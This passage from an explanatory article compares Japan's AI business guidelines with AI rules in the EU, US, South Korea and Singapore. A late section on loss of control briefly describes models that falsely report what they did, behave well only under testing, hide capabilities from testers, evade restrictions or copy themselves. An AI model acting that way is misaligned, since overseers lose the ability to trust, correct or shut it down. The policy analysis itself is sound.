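There is no penalty for ignoring these principles either, but the government will ask companies that do not comply to explain why. This makes the principles a little stronger than the guidelines, since a company that says nothing has left the government's request unanswered.

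On 27 November 2026 the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the Act. The bill would strengthen the state's authority, introduce penalties and oblige providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press understood the bill to be aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet.

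### The case for and against

Teramura, who negotiates for MIC abroad, is one of the clearest defenders of soft law. He told the panel in December 2025 that Japan wants to avoid regulation as far as possible because innovation in the AI industry is so important, and that the Southeast Asian officials he meets often agree. Jitsuzumi, a panel member, had also heard considerable support for international frameworks that countries join voluntarily. Ochiai, another member, thought Japan had struck a suitable balance and wanted each industry to manage its specific risks under shared general guidance. These views are reasonable, but support from other governments is weak evidence that a voluntary system protects people.

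Critics in the same process mostly wanted to improve soft law rather than replace it. One commenter pointed out that nothing compels companies to comply and proposed benefits for those that do. A panel member, whom the secretariat did not name, wanted to discuss compulsory safety demonstrations for physical AI and artificial general intelligence. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' minutes of the December meeting record no call for penalties. The strategy panel's outline is the most important dissent so far because it comes from within the government and is based on the view that voluntary measures are not enough against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

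Soft law is most convincing where a company would suffer from its own mistake. The machine-tool maker does not want its designs to leak, so good advice may be all it needs. The biased hiring tool is a harder case because the applicants bear most of the harm and may never find out. Sakuma noted that investors abroad are beginning to pay attention to such violations, and that this may eventually affect a company's reputation and value. Unless that happens, applicants have to rely on existing law and the employer's conscience. The new duty in the bill would not help them because it concerns cyberattacks.

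## How does the Japanese list compare with those of other countries?

At the national level, Japan, the United States and Singapore mostly give companies voluntary guidance, while the EU and South Korea have AI laws with fines.

| | Binding? | Who is addressed | How risks are sorted | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan:** AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 | No | AI developers, providers and business users | 21 kinds of harm in two classes | Nothing under the guidelines; other laws apply |
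| **EU:** AI Act | Yes | Mainly "providers" and "deployers" of AI | Tiers of use, plus rules for general-purpose models | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| **US:** NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | No | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Seven traits of trustworthy AI; 12 risks of generative AI | Nothing under the framework; other laws apply |
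| **South Korea:** AI Basic Act | Yes | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | "High-impact" uses, generative AI and very large models | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| **Singapore:** model frameworks for generative and agentic AI | No | AI developers and organisations that deploy AI | Mainly by area of action, such as testing or incident reporting | Nothing under the frameworks; other laws apply |

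The EU's terms differ from Japan's. An EU "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, which includes much of what Japan calls a developer. A "deployer" is roughly what Japan calls an AI business user.

The AI Act applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules with fines since August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect that month too, but according to the *AI Governance Handbook*, the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to move them to December 2027.

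South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is also small for a large company.

In the United States, NIST published its framework in January 2023 and the profile for generative AI in July 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the profile in January 2025, and that July he told NIST in his AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Japan's ministries still list disinformation, loss of diversity and environmental load. The profile is voluntary, but Texas offers a legal defence to companies that substantially follow it and discover their own violation through an internal review. Japanese companies have complained that they get no such reward for following the guidelines.

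Singapore published a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. The agent framework is already at version 1.5, according to *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI testing. LatticeFlow breaks it down into 18 risks and 94 controls. The agent framework starts by limiting which tools and data an agent can reach, and treats unauthorised actions and disruption of connected systems as separate risks. Japan's list spreads the same material over several headings, so a company that mainly worries about agents will probably find Singapore's framework easier to use.

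### Kinds of harm and kinds of use

Japan's ministries list risks and let each company judge how much they matter. EU lawmakers based their rules on how people use AI. They banned some uses, imposed strict requirements on others, required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and set no new rules for most other uses.

Japan and the EU treat emotion recognition in schools differently. In the version 1.2 appendix, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions a foreign case in which AI monitored children's faces in class to judge their state of mind, and calls for careful thought about whether such use is appropriate. The EU has banned using AI to infer emotions in schools and workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

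The EU's method gives companies more certainty and makes the most serious decisions for them, but it misses some risks. An engineer pasting a confidential design into a chatbot does not count as a high-risk use, so the EU's risk tiers do little to prevent the leak. A Japanese company that goes through the risk list would at least find the danger described.

Some people involved in Japan's guidelines wanted them to be closer to the EU's approach. In a comment that the secretariat of AIガバナンス検討会 reproduced in December 2025, one panel member strongly recommended separating high-risk applications, such as self-driving cars and medical devices, from low-risk ones, such as spam filters and product recommendations. The ministries settled for referring to the EU's list of high-risk uses. Companies can use this reference to see where to look for serious risks, but it doesn't require them to do anything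 about the risks they find.

### One hiring tool in three systems

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

At least three headings in Japan's risk list apply to AI used in hiring: discriminatory outputs, excessive dependence and inappropriate use of personal information. Under the fairness principle, the developer should look for bias in the training data and the algorithm, the provider should check the system's configuration and data, and the employer should watch for bias in what it enters. The employer should also consider letting a person intervene in decisions. In a footnote to the main text of version 1.2, MIC and METI call it "desirable" to take appropriate measures when someone disadvantaged by an AI evaluation asks for information. A rejected applicant can ask, but the guidelines do not oblige the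 employer to answer. Japan's ban on sex discrimination in recruitment applies whether or not the employer uses AI.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists recruitment as one of eight high-risk areas. Article 6(3) makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that puts every CV into the same format might qualify. However, a system in these areas that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so a tool that ranks people by their personal characteristics would almost certainly count as high-risk.

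A seller cannot avoid a high-risk classification in the EU by giving a product a modest name. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) stresses how much the EU's new guidance on classification depends on a system's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, that purpose includes what the seller promises in its instructions and advertising.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the seller will have to manage risks throughout the tool's life, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to assign competent people to that oversight, keep logs and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Applicants who are significantly affected by the decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

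This is much stronger protection than the Japanese footnote, but most of it does not apply yet. If the May 2026 timetable holds, applicants in the EU will have to rely on discrimination and data protection law until December 2027.

**The United States.** NIST's framework has four functions. The employer would assign responsibility for the tool ("govern"), work out whom it affects ("map"), test it ("measure") and act on the results ("manage"). NIST doesn't set a limit on bias, so the employer might use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies issued in 1978. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. That is below four-fifths (80%), which suggests a discriminatory effect but doesn't prove one.

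The legal pressure comes from outside the framework, so a seller that ignores NIST may face no penalty for that but may still be sued over the bias that NIST told it to measure. New York City requires an annual bias audit of certain hiring tools. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on discriminatory effects, but applicants can still sue. The following month, a federal court in California let older applicants proceed together with age discrimination claims against Workday, which sells screening software.

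South Korea also counts hiring among its high-impact uses.

### The 21 Japanese risks and NIST's 12

NIST's Generative AI Profile is the closest foreign equivalent of the Japanese list because it also sorts risks by harm. Eight of its 12 risks have a clear counterpart in the Japanese list. The profile adds about 200 suggested actions.

| NIST's risk | Closest Japanese headings |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | Hallucination and other errors |
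| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Biased outputs; discriminatory outputs; reproduction of bias; loss of diversity and inclusion |
| Human-AI configuration, such as over-reliance | Excessive dependence |
| Information integrity | Disinformation and misinformation; harm to democracy |
| Information security | Attacks; leaks of confidential information; misuse |
| Data privacy | Inappropriate use of personal information |
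| Intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and environmental load |
| Value chain and component integration | None |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | None |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | None |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | None |

The matches are loose. "Misuse" in Japan includes voice-cloning fraud, for example, which does not fit neatly under information security.

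Of the four NIST risks without a heading in the Japanese list, the value chain is the least worrying omission. This risk concerns faults that enter a product through data, models or software from other companies, and the guidelines' division of companies into developers, providers and business users is meant to deal with such problems. According to slides that the ministries prepared for AIガバナンス検討会 in March 2026, version 1.2 also advises developers to check that a model is authentic and that nobody has maliciously altered it.

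The gap on harmful content is harder to excuse. The list mentions hate speech only as the result of an attack on a chatbot, and none of its 21 headings covers sexual deepfakes of real people. A company that runs an image generator could read the whole list without finding one of the most obvious ways to abuse its product.

Seven Japanese headings have no counterpart among the 12 risks in NIST's profile: unemployment, infringement of professional qualifications, concentration of data and profits, financial loss, filter bubbles, accidents that endanger life, and black-boxing. This is partly because the profile covers only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and NIST's main framework deals separately with safety and with whether people can understand a system's decisions. Unemployment and concentration differ from the other five in that they concern the whole economy.

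### What Japan borrowed, and Appendix 9

The ministries drew on NIST for their 2025 classification, but the influence is hard to see. NIST groups harms by who or what suffers them (people, organisations or ecosystems), while Japan's two classes depend on where a risk comes from. NIST's grouping would separate a leak of a company's designs, which harms the company, from a leak of its customers' addresses, which harms the customers. This would help a company that tends to count only its own losses notice the harm to others.

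The borrowing is clearer in the rest of the guidelines. Appendix 9, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *別添9.海外ガイドライン等の参照先* (2026), is a table matching parts of the guidelines with passages in ten foreign and international documents. For instance, it refers developers preparing training data to NIST's sections on validity and on fairness. The table has NIST entries for the common principles, governance and all three kinds of business, but none for the risk list.

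Appendix 9 is a guide to sources and is of little use for checking compliance abroad. It covers the EU AI Act with a few recitals, a press release and Annex III. It leaves out NIST's Generative AI Profile, South Korea's law and both of Singapore's frameworks, and it still uses the 2018 edition of NIST's cybersecurity framework, which NIST replaced in 2024. The ministry warns that the foreign texts may change. Companies that want a fuller comparison with NIST can use the one from Japan's AI Safety Institute that MIC and METI mention in the main text.

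### Loss of control, deception and mass casualties

None of the 21 headings is mainly about people losing control of AI, models deceiving people, or criminals using AI to kill on a large scale.

The list covers loss of control in little more than its footnotes about AI systems that interact with each other. This is partly because the ministries chose to keep agentic AI in a footnote for the time being, as the March 2026 slides for AIガバナンス検討会 show. They planned to add a definition and risks in later years, after consulting outside literature.

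Deception, such as a model giving a false account of what it has done or behaving well only during tests, is almost absent from the Japanese list. The December 2025 draft by the secretariat of AIガバナンス検討会 came closer, describing agents that get around their restrictions or pose as other AI systems, and robots that teach themselves dangerous ways to reach a goal. The robot risk was the only physical AI risk for which the secretariat gave no incident, and it did not become a heading. Version 1.2 comes nearest when it warns developers that a language model's explanation of its own decision is only a plausible reason and does not reveal how the model decided. This warning concerns unreliable explanations more than deliberate deception.

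As for mass casualties, the heading on misuse covers malware and attacks that could stop critical infrastructure, but does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

NIST's profile includes CBRN weapons among its 12 risks, but it also omits loss of control and deception by models. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems.

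The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the ministries reproduce for developers of advanced AI, fills part of the gap. In the version 1.1 appendix from MIC and METI, the code asks developers to pay attention to these risks, among others, when they test their systems:

- AI that makes it easier to develop, acquire or use CBRN weapons, including for groups that are not states
- AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems
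- AI that can control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city or field of activity

Japan asks the relevant companies to consider mass-casualty misuse. The code also covers self-copying, which is one way loss of control might happen, but it does not name loss of control in general or deception by models. It asks organisations to share information about attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards, but that term means people and organisations involved with AI.

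The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also tells these developers to guard against models that deceive their testers, for instance by hiding what they can do.

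The two codes differ even more in what developers do with the results. Under the Hiroshima code, developers test for the listed risks "as appropriate" and take suitable measures. Under the EU code, they decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and do not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They also report to the Commission's AI Office on the model and on serious incidents. Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act obliges every developer of such models to assess and reduce these risks, so a company that does not sign has to show that it complies in another way.

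It makes sense to leave weapons testing to developers, since a shop with a chatbot cannot do it. But loss of control also concerns ordinary companies, because they now give agents access to their files and accounts. In the English edition of version 1.1, the Hiroshima code is in the appendix for developers. It starts on page 118, about a hundred pages after the start of the risk list, so a business user has little reason to read that far.

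### Selling in the EU

MIC and METI tell companies that work across borders to obey local law, and note that which law applies can depend on where the customers and even the training servers are. The AI Act covers a Japanese company that sells an AI system in the EU, even if the company has no office there. The Act can also apply if the company runs the system in Japan but the output is used in the EU.

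Such a company must first check that its product is not banned. An interview tool that reads candidates' emotions, for example, could break the ban on emotion recognition at work. If the product is high-risk, the company will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling it, though it can do this itself for hiring tools. It will also have to put the CE mark on the product, enter it in an EU database, appoint a representative in the EU, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models already have separate duties, including a policy on copyright and a public summary of their training data.

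Records kept under the Japanese guidelines, such as those of training data, bias tests and assigned responsibilities, would be useful for the EU's technical documentation. They do not replace the assessment, however, and a Japanese company may score a risk as minor and still find its product on the EU's high-risk list.
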